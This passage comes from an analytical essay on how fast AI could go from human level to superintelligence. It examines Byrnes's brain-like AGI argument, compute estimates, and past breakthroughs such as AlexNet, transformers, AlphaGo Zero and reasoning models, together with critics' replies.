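Byrnes's argument does not depend on recursive self-improvement. He borrows a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of an AI's improvement equals the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Most people who predict a fast takeoff expect AIs doing research to increase the effort enormously. Byrnes expects the right algorithm to make the difficulty fall so sharply that ordinary human effort is enough. He agrees that the new AI would eventually become excellent at AI research, but he thinks it would by then be excellent at everything else too, and that its research would shorten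 an already short takeoff only slightly.

### A simple algorithm that nobody has found

Byrnes describes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as about 100 million repeating units with around six layers each. He says they all run more or less the same learning algorithm from a random start. For readers who doubt this, he offers a broader argument based on the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible letters, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 150 trillion connections, so the genome holds at most one bit for every 25,000 of them. That is too little to specify them individually, so people must acquire most of what they know by learning.

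Byrnes adds that humans have not evolved very far from chimpanzees, yet they invented farming, computers and rockets with this one brain design. People get better at operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without a research project first. He expects one AGI design to learn new work in the same way.

This is good evidence that a general learning algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that it is simple. The algorithm could be very complicated without being a list of 150 trillion connections. One commenter suggested that the brain might depend on some 20 separate innovations, each hard to find. Evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful, so an AI with only some of the 20 should be useful too, perhaps as an unskilled worker or a very expensive expert. Researchers might build such an AI and then need years to find the remaining innovations.

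Another reader compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine step by step from cruder working machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes's own answer was that an incomplete brain-like AI might well do something, but nothing that LLMs couldn't already do, so it would not yet count as impressive. With that answer, his conclusion depends on when he starts measuring the takeoff, and no longer much on the algorithm being simple.

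The longest reply to Byrnes is a comment almost certainly by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The commenter points out that a simple idea can still take years to turn into a working system. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but developing it took many years of research. He also thinks the brain looks far more complicated than an LLM.

Several new designs, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, perform about as well as the transformer but not much better. A third commenter took this to mean that they all face the same limit and that most gains come from scale. Somebody else replied that the limit might belong to the general approach they share. If developers train every design to predict text, a change of design alone may not tell us much about an algorithm that learns in another way. The same commenter quoted Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist, who has written that machine-learning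 models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If so, LLMs may already have something like a cortex, and AGI could be an LLM with only the equivalent of other brain regions added.

Byrnes thinks the cortex is the part of the brain that LLMs lack. But he also says that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do, so neither side can appeal to settled science on this point.

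### The computing power it would need

Byrnes guesses that about one consumer gaming chip would be enough to train and run human-level AGI. He bases this mostly on his views about what the brain computes, which he does not defend in the post. He also estimates that training would take 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) and to get from a random start to adult human level in "maybe a couple weeks".

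These figures don't quite fit together. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second when it runs at some 40% of its peak, so ten of them do 4 × 10¹⁵. The training time is then

2 × 10²² / (4 × 10¹⁵ per second) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days.

To finish in two weeks, researchers would need 41 chips, or an algorithm that used about a quarter as much computation. Twenty chips would be enough if less precise arithmetic doubled their speed. For a guess this rough, a factor of four is a small error, and 58 days agrees better with another of Byrnes's assumptions, that the AI would grow up more than 100 times faster than a person. Fitting 20 years into 58 days requires a speed-up of about 126 times, while fitting them into two weeks would require about 520.

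Byrnes says that training on the gaming chip might take "many months", but 2 × 10²² operations would take more than six years at 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a generous rate for a 2025 chip.

| Total training computation | Time on ten H100s | H100s needed for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²¹ operations (implied by "a couple weeks") | 2 weeks | 10 |
| 2 × 10²² (a thousandth of GPT-4) | 58 days | 41 |
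| 3 × 10²³ (one estimate for a human brain up to adulthood) | 2.4 years | 620 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 160 years | 41,000 |

If Byrnes is wrong by a factor of 15, as in the third row, a well-funded startup could still afford the chips. A larger error would weaken his case mainly by reducing the number of attempts. In two years, a group with ten H100s could do 12 consecutive training runs of 58 days each, but could not finish one that took 2.4 years. New algorithms rarely work the first time, so his two-year limit requires either training runs that need little compute or a group that already has hundreds of chips.

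Greenblatt draws a different conclusion from the idea that training could take so little compute. If researchers can eventually train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, a less efficient version of the same method should work earlier on a big cluster. He expects somebody to train such a version, capable of automating large parts of AI research, more than a year before a gaming chip is enough. The world would then have some warning, and the first dangerous system would belong to an organisation with a data centre.

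Byrnes doubts that these early versions would be used much. If computing is cheap, a small group has little need for revenue, and an engineer preparing today's model for customers could be building a much better one instead. This is plausible for a group that is nearly finished, but less so for a large company that has just found a working method that wastes computing power. Such a company already owns the chips and would want to find out what they can do.

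### Learning without imitation

LLMs reached many human abilities quickly because they learned from what people had written. Byrnes thinks this also keeps them close to existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work its own way up, like AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In his account, reaching the level of a skilled human takes a great deal of work, and going far beyond it takes very little more. Every obstacle to superintelligence that he can think of would also have stopped the AI earlier, before it could use language or do intellectual work that LLMs can't. (Greenblatt objects that chess and Go programs actually spent years within the human range.)

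Byrnes gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created although nobody around them used a grammatical language they could learn. He says an LLM with no grammatical language in its training data would never do this. A reader replied that Mordatch and Abbeel had come close to this in 2017. They trained a group of networks in a shared environment without any language data, and the networks began to exchange symbols with interpretable meanings. The symbols were far from a real language, but the result suggests that the difference between the children and LLMs lies partly in how people train networks.

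Greenblatt's main objection is that developers would combine the new method with others rather than use it in its pure form. Nearly any approach to AI allows a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. Human brains do little imitation of the LLM kind, but he thinks they would probably do better if somebody could modify them to learn from the best human data, using 10²⁶ operations of computation. Developers would add imitation to a brain-like AI because it would give them useful results sooner, from a weaker system. They might also combine the new method with an LLM. AlphaProof already combined imitation with reinforcement learning.

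Byrnes answered with an example in which Bob says something that Alice doesn't understand, and she replies "huh?". An LLM in her place would become more likely to say what Bob said in the same situation. Byrnes thinks installing that reflex in Alice's brain would get in the way of her understanding. He accepts that being able to predict what Bob will say helps Alice, but she can predict it without repeating it. Greenblatt replied that the name doesn't matter. He argued that if data from humans helps a system at all, it will make the system's progress through the human range of ability more gradual, and that the relevant question is whether developers can find some use for the data, not whether the brain's own algorithm could.

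Greenblatt has the better of this exchange, I think most readers would agree, at least as far as it concerns what companies would try.

However, he leaves Byrnes one possible reply, which is that a mixture no better than an LLM doesn't count, because the two years begin only when the new method does something LLMs can't.

Under that defence, the takeoff starts later as LLMs improve, because a brain-like AI has to do more before anyone considers it relevant. The remaining distance to superintelligence then shrinks almost by definition. If LLMs could do most intellectual work by 2033, a takeoff that began only when something surpassed them might well be short. But it would begin in a world that LLMs had already transformed, and Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive in one "not wildly different from today's". Greenblatt noticed a similar problem with Byrnes's analogy between LLMs and the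 Go programs before AlphaGo. Taken seriously, the analogy implies that LLMs will automate a good deal of human work first, and that the new method will then need a year or two and vast computing power to beat the best people.

### What would slow it down

Byrnes says an AI could surpass a human brain by having more neurons, running faster, caring more about ideas than about status, or making copies of itself that pool what they learn. He also tries to answer the kind of objection he expects from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for predicting a gradual takeoff. The objection is that these advantages would not all arrive at once, because developers could use speed and copying before AI reaches human level to make up for its weaknesses elsewhere.

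Byrnes replies that gradual progress would require an obstacle that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, he adds, they could look for help in 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain, which would become much easier to use once somebody understood the broad outline.

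Greenblatt suggests that an inefficient algorithm could slow the takeoff. The first version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at some specific tasks. Removing that inefficiency would take a while. Until then, progress would depend on how fast companies could add computing power, and eventually on how fast the world could make chips. He considers Byrnes's version possible but unlikely, especially before AI can automate AI research.

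The rate at which LLMs have become more efficient gives some idea of how long "a while" might be. Byrnes collects three estimates of that rate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold from the falling price of open models. At these rates, a thousandfold improvement takes between five and seven years. If brain-like AI improved at the same pace, the takeoff would last far longer than Byrnes's two years.

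He denies that the pace would carry over. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he says that describing LLM progress as a long series of small improvements is somewhat misleading, and true only because LLMs rely so heavily on data and computing power. Experiments partly support him. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured the effect. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others they found in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold. Together these make up less than a 100-fold gain, leaving a factor of at least 220 still to be explained.

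MIT FutureTech's summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gains to innovations that help more as computation increases. So the history of LLMs does not show that every new method needs years of small fixes. But it also doesn't suggest that a breakthrough is likely to come from someone with little hardware. If a method's advantage grows with scale, somebody with ten H100s may see nothing special in it, and a company with a large data centre may be the first to find out what it can do.

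A commenter on a different post also argued for a short interval, but without assuming cheap training, writing that the missing method could appear at any time and reach the scale of the largest models within a year. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks did roughly that in 2025, when it went from a new technique to a central part of training at every leading company. That example shows how quickly companies adopt a method that works, but it didn't produce superintelligence, so it doesn't show how much more work that would take.

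Greenblatt also doubts that brain-like AI is the most likely breakthrough, even if the breakthrough is very different from an LLM. Byrnes's timescale applies only to brain-like AI, so this doubt limits how much his argument adds to the overall forecast. If someone thinks there is a 40% chance that the breakthrough will be brain-like AI, and a 50% chance that brain-like AI would take off in under a year, Byrnes's argument adds 20 percentage points to the probability of such a takeoff. Any further probability has to come from other kinds of breakthrough, which might be able to imitate people and might need far more computing power.

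### Whether brains really learn from less data

A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while developers train a leading LLM on tens of trillions of tokens. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II, needed about 18 years of recorded human games and 13,300 years of play against itself to reach the top rank. A person can become competitive in under a year. Many people conclude that the brain must have a much better algorithm.

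*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (June 2026) argues that most of the difference has other causes. Comparisons usually set a person with years of experience against a network that starts with none. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects and people move. In a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, the time people needed to finish a simple video game rose from under two minutes to over 20 when the researchers disguised the main visual clues, such as what a ladder or an enemy looks like.

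Children also take in much more than words. By the post's estimate, a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a very large text collection contains. AI can also learn quickly in some settings if it builds a model of its environment and practises inside it. EfficientZero V2 does this, and its average score across 26 Atari games was above the human baseline after about two hours of play on each. It beat the human score on 15 of them but did very badly on some that required long exploration.

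The last explanation is size. Larger networks need less data, and the brain has about 15 times as many connections as the largest LLM is rumoured to have adjustable weights. It is possible to check how much this could explain, using the formula that the post cites from Hoffmann and colleagues. The formula predicts an LLM's error *L* from its number of weights *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

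*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *E*, *A* and *B* are constants, and later corrections put α at about 0.35 and β at about 0.37. When developers divide a fixed computing budget optimally, the last two terms are nearly equal. A model 15 times larger than one trained this way would reach the same error with about a quarter of the data, and even an infinitely large model would need about a seventh. The gap in words is more than 100,000-fold, so if a formula for text models applies to brains at all, size explains very little of the gap. Most of the explanation has to come from earlier experience and the other senses.

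Byrnes replied in the comments that the other senses can't matter that much either. He estimates that over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else. He also proposed a fairer version of the driving comparison, in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car. He says no existing algorithm could then drive like a person, because otherwise somebody would have done this instead of spending years on specialised systems.

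The post's author put a 60% chance on a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 learning to drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving, but agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. The author and Byrnes therefore disagree mostly about how unfamiliar those ideas will be and how much computing they will need. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the computing power for training AGI at a thousand gaming chips or more, because most known ways to learn more from each example require more computation per example. It concludes that governments could still control AGI by controlling large amounts of computing power. But at the speeds used above, a thousand gaming chips are equal to about 250 H100s, which a great many companies can afford, so the conclusion holds only if training AGI requires well above that minimum.

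Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, expects training to need both less data and less computation. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he proposes training extremely large networks at very high learning rates on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets. If it worked, this modest change in method would produce a big leap in capability, and every major company could try it with its existing equipment. Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) gives a reason for caution about any such leap. Patel doubts that training has become much more data-efficient in recent years, and thinks AI has improved mainly because companies supply more and better data.

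Byrnes says his main reason for expecting AGI to need little compute is his estimate of how much the brain computes, not data efficiency. A complete explanation of the data gap would not change that estimate, but it would remove one of the more intuitive reasons to believe that a far better algorithm exists.

### How Byrnes's view of LLMs has changed

In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes said he had not installed a coding agent himself but believed reports that they could work for hours. He had never had a firm opinion on how far LLMs would get, he said, but they could now do more than he would have guessed. He also withdrew his earlier prediction that LLMs would "plateau". He observed that chess programs have not plateaued, since they keep getting better at chess. He now says that LLMs will keep improving but will never match the brain in certain respects.

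The most important of these is building new ideas on top of other new ideas. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of LLMs in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. People in a similar position invented language, science and the world economy. He thinks LLMs would not, because they would have to keep everything they discovered in their context windows. He expects that training each model on the best work of the previous one would not solve this, because errors would get into the weights, lead to further errors, and make the models worse in the long run.

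If he is wrong about that and somebody makes it work, the breakthrough will be an addition to LLMs. It would start from a system that already contains most of the knowledge people have written down, and a company with a very large data centre would probably own it. The takeoff could still be fast, but the scenario of a small group with a few chips would mostly no longer apply.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar difficulty. Companies now use a lot of it, and if it already supplied most of an LLM's ability, LLMs would no longer have the ceiling that Byrnes attributes to imitation. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), he argues that imitation still contributes far more. Even if half of the computation went into reinforcement learning, he writes, it might provide only 0.01% of the information that a model takes in. He adds that models still reason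 in readable language, which they learned from people, and that nothing in pure reinforcement learning would keep that reasoning readable.

A little information can make a large difference, however, as an example from the comments shows. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 10⁻²⁰, so in practice it never will. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 95% per step, the chance becomes 36%. The model has not learned any new kind of step, so Byrnes can fairly say that imitation supplied the ideas, but the ability will look new to anyone who watches only what the model can do.

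Byrnes's standard for real discovery is AlphaZero, which surpassed everything people had worked out about chess and Go over centuries in training runs of 72 hours. He has seen nothing comparable from LLMs. Mathematicians can usually follow an LLM's new proof with concepts they already have, which he compares to learning a stranger's name. He wrote that before OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, and experts will need time to see whether any of them contain new concepts as well as new results.

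Byrnes still believes that LLMs will never manage a certain kind of "figuring things out", but admits that he finds it hard to turn this into predictions about what they will or won't do, which makes his view of LLMs difficult to test. His claim about takeoff is also difficult to test, because he says the new method will look like a minor research topic until two years or less before superintelligence. If brain-like AI remained a minor research topic for a decade, that would fit his forecast and the view that no such breakthrough is coming equally well.

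## How quickly past AI breakthroughs took effect

Nobody can test Byrnes's two-year limit until the new method arrives, but past AI breakthroughs give some idea of how fast one can change what machines do. The best recent examples are deep learning in 2012, the transformer in 2017, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero later that year, and reasoning models in 2024.

A new method can make performance jump, make it improve faster from then on, or leave the trend unchanged. One way to measure a jump is to count the years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a program's error rate has been falling by 2 percentage points a year and a new method cuts it by 10 points at once, the jump is worth five years. Researchers call a large jump a discontinuity. For Ruthenis's forecast to come true, performance would have to jump enormously, or jump by less and then improve extremely fast.

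### Deep learning in 2012

ImageNet was a yearly competition in which programs had to name the main object in a photograph, with five guesses per photograph. The best program's error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network from the University of Toronto, cut it to 16%. That drop equaled about four years of progress at the earlier pace of about 2.4 points a year, though that pace is based on only two competitions. The error rate then kept falling faster than it had before 2012, to under 4% in 2015. Within about two years of AlexNet, nearly all the serious competitors were using deep networks.

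According to *AI Generations* (2025), the deep-learning era could not have begun without decades of earlier work on algorithms. LeCun and colleagues had trained a network of the same general type as AlexNet to read handwritten digits in 1989. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) describes a recent experiment in which Andrej Karpathy retrained the 1989 network with modern techniques, kept its original size, and cut its errors by 60%. This type of network therefore became dominant about 25 years after the 1989 paper, or two years after AlexNet.

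After the jump, improvement became gradual again. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 15 months.

### The transformer and the LSTM

Before the transformer, most of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design from 1997. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and compresses it into a fixed-size summary, so it can lose details that matter later. A transformer keeps the earlier tokens available and uses attention to draw on any of them directly. It can also process all the tokens in a training passage at once, which makes much better use of large numbers of chips. Attention had been in use since 2014 when "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017. Within about two years, transformers had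 the best results on most language benchmarks.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text and compared networks with equal numbers of weights. LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. Byrnes uses this comparison in *Foom & Doom 1* to argue that a different method can follow a different curve, so the curves for LLMs are no guide to brain-like AI. But he is mainly interested in how performance depends on computing power, whereas this comparison concerns the number of weights.

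One of Ruthenis's defenders in the comments on *A Bear Case* claimed that language models had no smooth scaling laws before the transformer. (A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as its size, data or computing power grows.) Another reader cited a counterexample, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017), which reported results for LSTMs and another older design trained on increasing amounts of text. For both, error was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.066, so each doubling of the data reduced error by about 4.5%. Adding layers to the LSTM raised its error slightly but did not change the rate at which error fell with more data.

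Kaplan and colleagues later found an exponent of −0.095 for transformers, or 6.4% less error per doubling. The difference may not be due to the transformer design, because Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of −0.094 when an older type of network predicted characters instead of words. Changing the units of text can therefore change the exponent about as much as changing the design appears to. Only an experiment that keeps everything else the same can separate the two effects.

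Gundlach and colleagues ran such an experiment and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimated a gap of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs. Extrapolating to 2023 gives a 352-fold gap, even for an early version of the transformer. Their largest network had only 29 million weights, so this last figure assumes that the trends hold far beyond the range they tested.

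The answer also depends on which LSTM one chooses. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modernised LSTM achieves lower training error than a transformer with the same amount of computation. Its designers could draw on years of later research, but the result suggests that LSTMs still had a lot of room for improvement when most researchers stopped working on them.

### AlphaGo Zero and the human range

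Go programs played like good amateurs for years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest, guessed that a program would need about ten more years to beat a top professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games and then improved through reinforcement learning, by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, 19 months after the match, learned without the human games. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi that December.

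Byrnes's analogy between brain-like AI and AlphaZero depends on how little it takes to get from skilled play to superhuman play. Greenblatt's comment on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates this from a training run of AlphaGo Zero. Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a game. At hour 15 of the run, the program was at about Elo 2400, roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human. Twenty-five hours later, it had reached 4000, somewhat better than the best human.

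Greenblatt then compares the gain in strength with the computation used. The run had used about 2.7 times as much computation by hour 40 as by hour 15. If there are between 100,000 and a million serious players, the gain was about 1.9 standard deviations (a measure of how widely players' abilities vary), or a little over four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation.

Greenblatt thinks this is too fast to be typical. Progress within one run can look misleadingly quick, because the network may be smaller than would be most efficient for the higher level, and because developers adjust the training settings during the run. The final version of AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and apparently needed more computation to reach the same two ratings. He therefore allows for two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase.

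He places a skilled human 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it, a gap of 5.5.

| Gain per tenfold increase in computation | Extra computation to cover the gap |
|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times |

Greenblatt's own rounded range is 30 to 300 times. The last row uses the rate he expects in practice when AIs are matching top humans, which is much slower than any rate in the Go example.

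The same run supports Byrnes, who counts researchers' work, because nobody had to invent anything between hours 15 and 40. It also supports Greenblatt, who counts computation, because a factor of 30 to 300 matters a great deal to a small group. If ten H100s took 58 days to reach a skilled level, as in the earlier estimate, they would need roughly 5 to 50 years to go on to a strongly superhuman level without a better algorithm. A company with 3,000 H100s could do it in two months even at the upper figure.

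Go is also unusually easy for a computer to practise, and even in board games AlphaZero did not displace all its rivals. In chess, the leading program, Stockfish, added a small neural network to its older search method in 2020 and has mostly stayed ahead of programs built on AlphaZero's design.

### Reasoning models in 2024

Researchers were already prompting LLMs to reason step by step in 2022. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, used reinforcement learning to make that reasoning longer and more reliable. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model and its training method in January 2025, and the other leading companies had reasoning models within months. This was the fastest adoption of the four, partly because companies could apply the new training to models they already had.

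Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked which best predicted later results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That was five months before the reasoning model o1 appeared, so either the date is imprecise or reasoning models were not the only cause.

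Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, although the resulting models cost more to run. The computation used for notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so this was like getting 20 months of that growth at once. Individual abilities can appear quite suddenly even when an index that combines many tests rises fairly smoothly. For example, a reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that reinforcement learning on checkable problems made possible advanced mathematics and programming that had been far beyond GPT-4.

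| Breakthrough | Important precursor | Time to dominance | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (2012) | Digit-reading networks, 1989 | About 2 years | Jump worth about 4 years, then a steeper slope |
| Transformer (2017) | Attention, 2014 | About 2 years | No clear jump, perhaps a steeper slope |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero (2017) | AlphaGo, 2016 | About 2 years in Go, never outright in chess | Big jump with AlphaGo, then further gains |
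| Reasoning models (2024) | Step-by-step prompting, 2022 | Under a year | Slope nearly doubled |

### Leaps in design and leaps in performance

Ruthenis argued in the comments on *A Bear Case* that human invention proceeds by leaps and, unlike evolution or the training of neural networks, is not limited to small changes. Nobody arrived at the aeroplane by gradually modifying carriages, or at the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. He considered the transformer a leap of the same kind.

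One critic replied by citing the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Contestants made the training 15 times faster with 21 innovations, which affected almost every part of the system, from the attention mechanism to the version of the software library. Each innovation made training about 14% faster on average. The contest shows that small improvements can add up to a large one. But its goal is fixed and an existing design can already meet it, so the contest can't show whether small improvements would give LLMs an ability they lack.

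Ruthenis conceded that there may be a continuous path through the space of human ideas, but maintained that the best technology for a job often doesn't descend from the previous best, as with horses and cars. He expects AGI to come from a line of research that is currently out of favour. The critic agreed that new technologies often don't descend from the ones they replace, but disputed that performance usually jumps when they take over. For example, people had ice shipped from Maine before there were refrigerators, and early refrigerators contaminated the ice with ammonia. The critic thought rockets were the only real discontinuity among the examples they discussed.

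Ruthenis suggested that this pattern occurs because new approaches tend to look promising in theory but work badly at first. Everyone switches only after people have tinkered with them enough to make them slightly better than the old technology. This explanation is plausible, but it counts against the one-year forecast. If brain-like AI follows the same pattern, it will be only a little better than LLMs when people start to take it seriously, and all the sudden progress the forecast predicts will have to come afterwards.

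The critic also estimated how sudden that progress would have to be. If the breakthrough comes in 2033, about eight years after the exchange, and AI hardly improves before then, AI would have to make roughly eight years' worth of progress in one year to take over within that year. The slope of progress would have to become about eight times steeper. The critic read a graph from Epoch AI as showing that the slope for language models changed less than twofold when transformers replaced LSTMs. In another comment, Thomas Kwa adds that the graph shows basically no jump then, and that even the change in slope may come from a change in how the data were measured.

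The eightfold figure assumes that takeover is eight years of ordinary progress away, but nobody knows whether it is. If it were 20 years away, progress would have to be 20 times faster. If LLMs kept improving until 2033, much less of that progress would remain to be made. The critic guessed that a new architecture might appear in 2027, overtake the transformer in 2029 and then speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Kwa gave even odds that another big architectural innovation would change only the rate of progress, and thought that any jump might be small.

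Estimates of how much the transformer improved efficiency allow a rough check that doesn't depend on reading a graph. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computation needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months. The table shows how many years of progress at that rate would equal the transformer's gain. The last column also accounts for the 4.1-fold yearly growth in computation.

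| Estimated gain from the transformer | Years of progress in algorithms | Years of progress in algorithms and computation |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 77-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, at 2017 scale) | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 352-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 scale) | 5.9 | 2.4 |

Even the largest estimate falls short of eight years. But the calculation is partly circular, because the average rate of progress in algorithms includes the transformer's own contribution. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, all other advances in algorithms together made training only about 9.5 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a 352-fold gain equals almost 30 years of progress in algorithms, though still less than four years once growth in computing power is included. So the transformer can have been a huge advance in algorithms and still be hard to see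 on a graph of overall performance, because so much of the improvement came from growth in computing power.

### A few large steps or many small ones

Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that most of the progress in algorithms came from the move from LSTMs to transformers. The researchers account for a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, which allows gains that multiply to be added, the move to transformers supplied 72% of that total. Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing computation between larger models and more data, supplied about 16%, and all other innovations about 12%. The researchers conclude that progress in algorithms has been uneven, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture.

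This favours Ruthenis's picture of invention over the one suggested by the nanoGPT contest. It also fits Byrnes's view that people exaggerate the long series of small improvements to LLMs. Small improvements may even add up to less than their individual gains suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, the total gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

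Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the same period. Better data might explain some of the difference. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because the usual estimates include improvements in data. Many small innovations that Gundlach and colleagues did not test could also explain the difference. They warn that better training settings for the LSTM might have reduced the transformer's lead.

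Historical data alone can't settle how quickly past AI breakthroughs took effect. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 statistical models on their collection of language-model results. The one they chose assumes smooth exponential progress, but models that let the slopes change fitted almost as well.

If the large steps are real, progress still looked smooth because the transformer's advantage grew with computing power, which companies added steadily. That single discovery therefore kept producing improvements for years after 2017, and someone who saw only the results could easily have mistaken them for a series of new ideas.

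### How often technologies jump

AI offers few cases to study, so forecasters also look at other technologies. Hernandez and Brown summarise a 2013 survey by the researcher Katja Grace, who compared several decades of progress in algorithms and hardware across chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Improvements were mostly incremental and fairly smooth over a period of years. Algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware did. Grace warned that the figures probably overstated the speed of progress, because people notice and measure fast-moving fields.

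Her survey found smooth progress in Go, but it ended before AlphaGo, which was one of the most famous jumps in AI. So decades of steady progress in a field don't rule out a sudden change in the next few years.

Byrnes accepts in *Foom & Doom 1* that sudden breakthroughs are rather rare in technologies that could make a lot of money, at least when somebody could have made them years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase wheels and the bat show that people can overlook an easy idea for a long time, but neither transformed its field's capabilities within a year. The nuclear example is closer to what he has in mind, because it first needed discoveries in physics, and he thinks AI may need an equally basic discovery about learning.

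### What four cases leave open

None of the four breakthroughs led to a takeoff, but four is a small sample. If every major breakthrough had a 50% chance of starting a takeoff, four in a row would pass without one only 6% of the time. With a 25% chance, that would happen 32% of the time. The record therefore makes it hard to believe that most AI breakthroughs cause takeoffs, but it is consistent with a one-in-four chance.

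The forecast also concerns a breakthrough that reaches AGI, which none of the four did. Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, expects a new paradigm to start where LLMs stop and continue at about the same rate, which is a natural reading of the history. Byrnes would answer that the transformer and reasoning models both improved systems that imitate human text, so they are the wrong kind of precedent. His closest precedent is AlphaGo Zero, but results in one board game can't establish how an AI that learns about the whole world would behave. Ruthenis preferred to reason directly about how AI works rather than compare it with past technologies.

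Computing power is another important difference between those breakthroughs and the next one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the discovery that many algorithms work better at larger scale as weak evidence against using past progress in algorithms to predict future progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which a better algorithm improves AI only as long as there is enough computing power to exploit it. In that model, a much better algorithm changes little until more chips arrive.

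The transformer came out when training runs were small, and its full advantage took years to emerge as they grew. A successor in the 2030s would appear when enormous data centres already existed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that if the transformer had not been discovered until 2023, it would have cut the computation companies needed by a factor of about 350 almost at once, instead of by 77 in 2017 and more later. Discovering it later would have made it look much more like a sudden jump.

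## Whether data centres and AI researchers would shorten the takeoff

The transformer's inventors didn't have the huge stock of AI chips that companies own today, or AI systems that could help with research. The existing chips could spare the developers of a new method years of building data centres. AI systems could then improve the method much faster than human researchers would, and each improvement might also make those systems better at research.

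### Computing power that already exists

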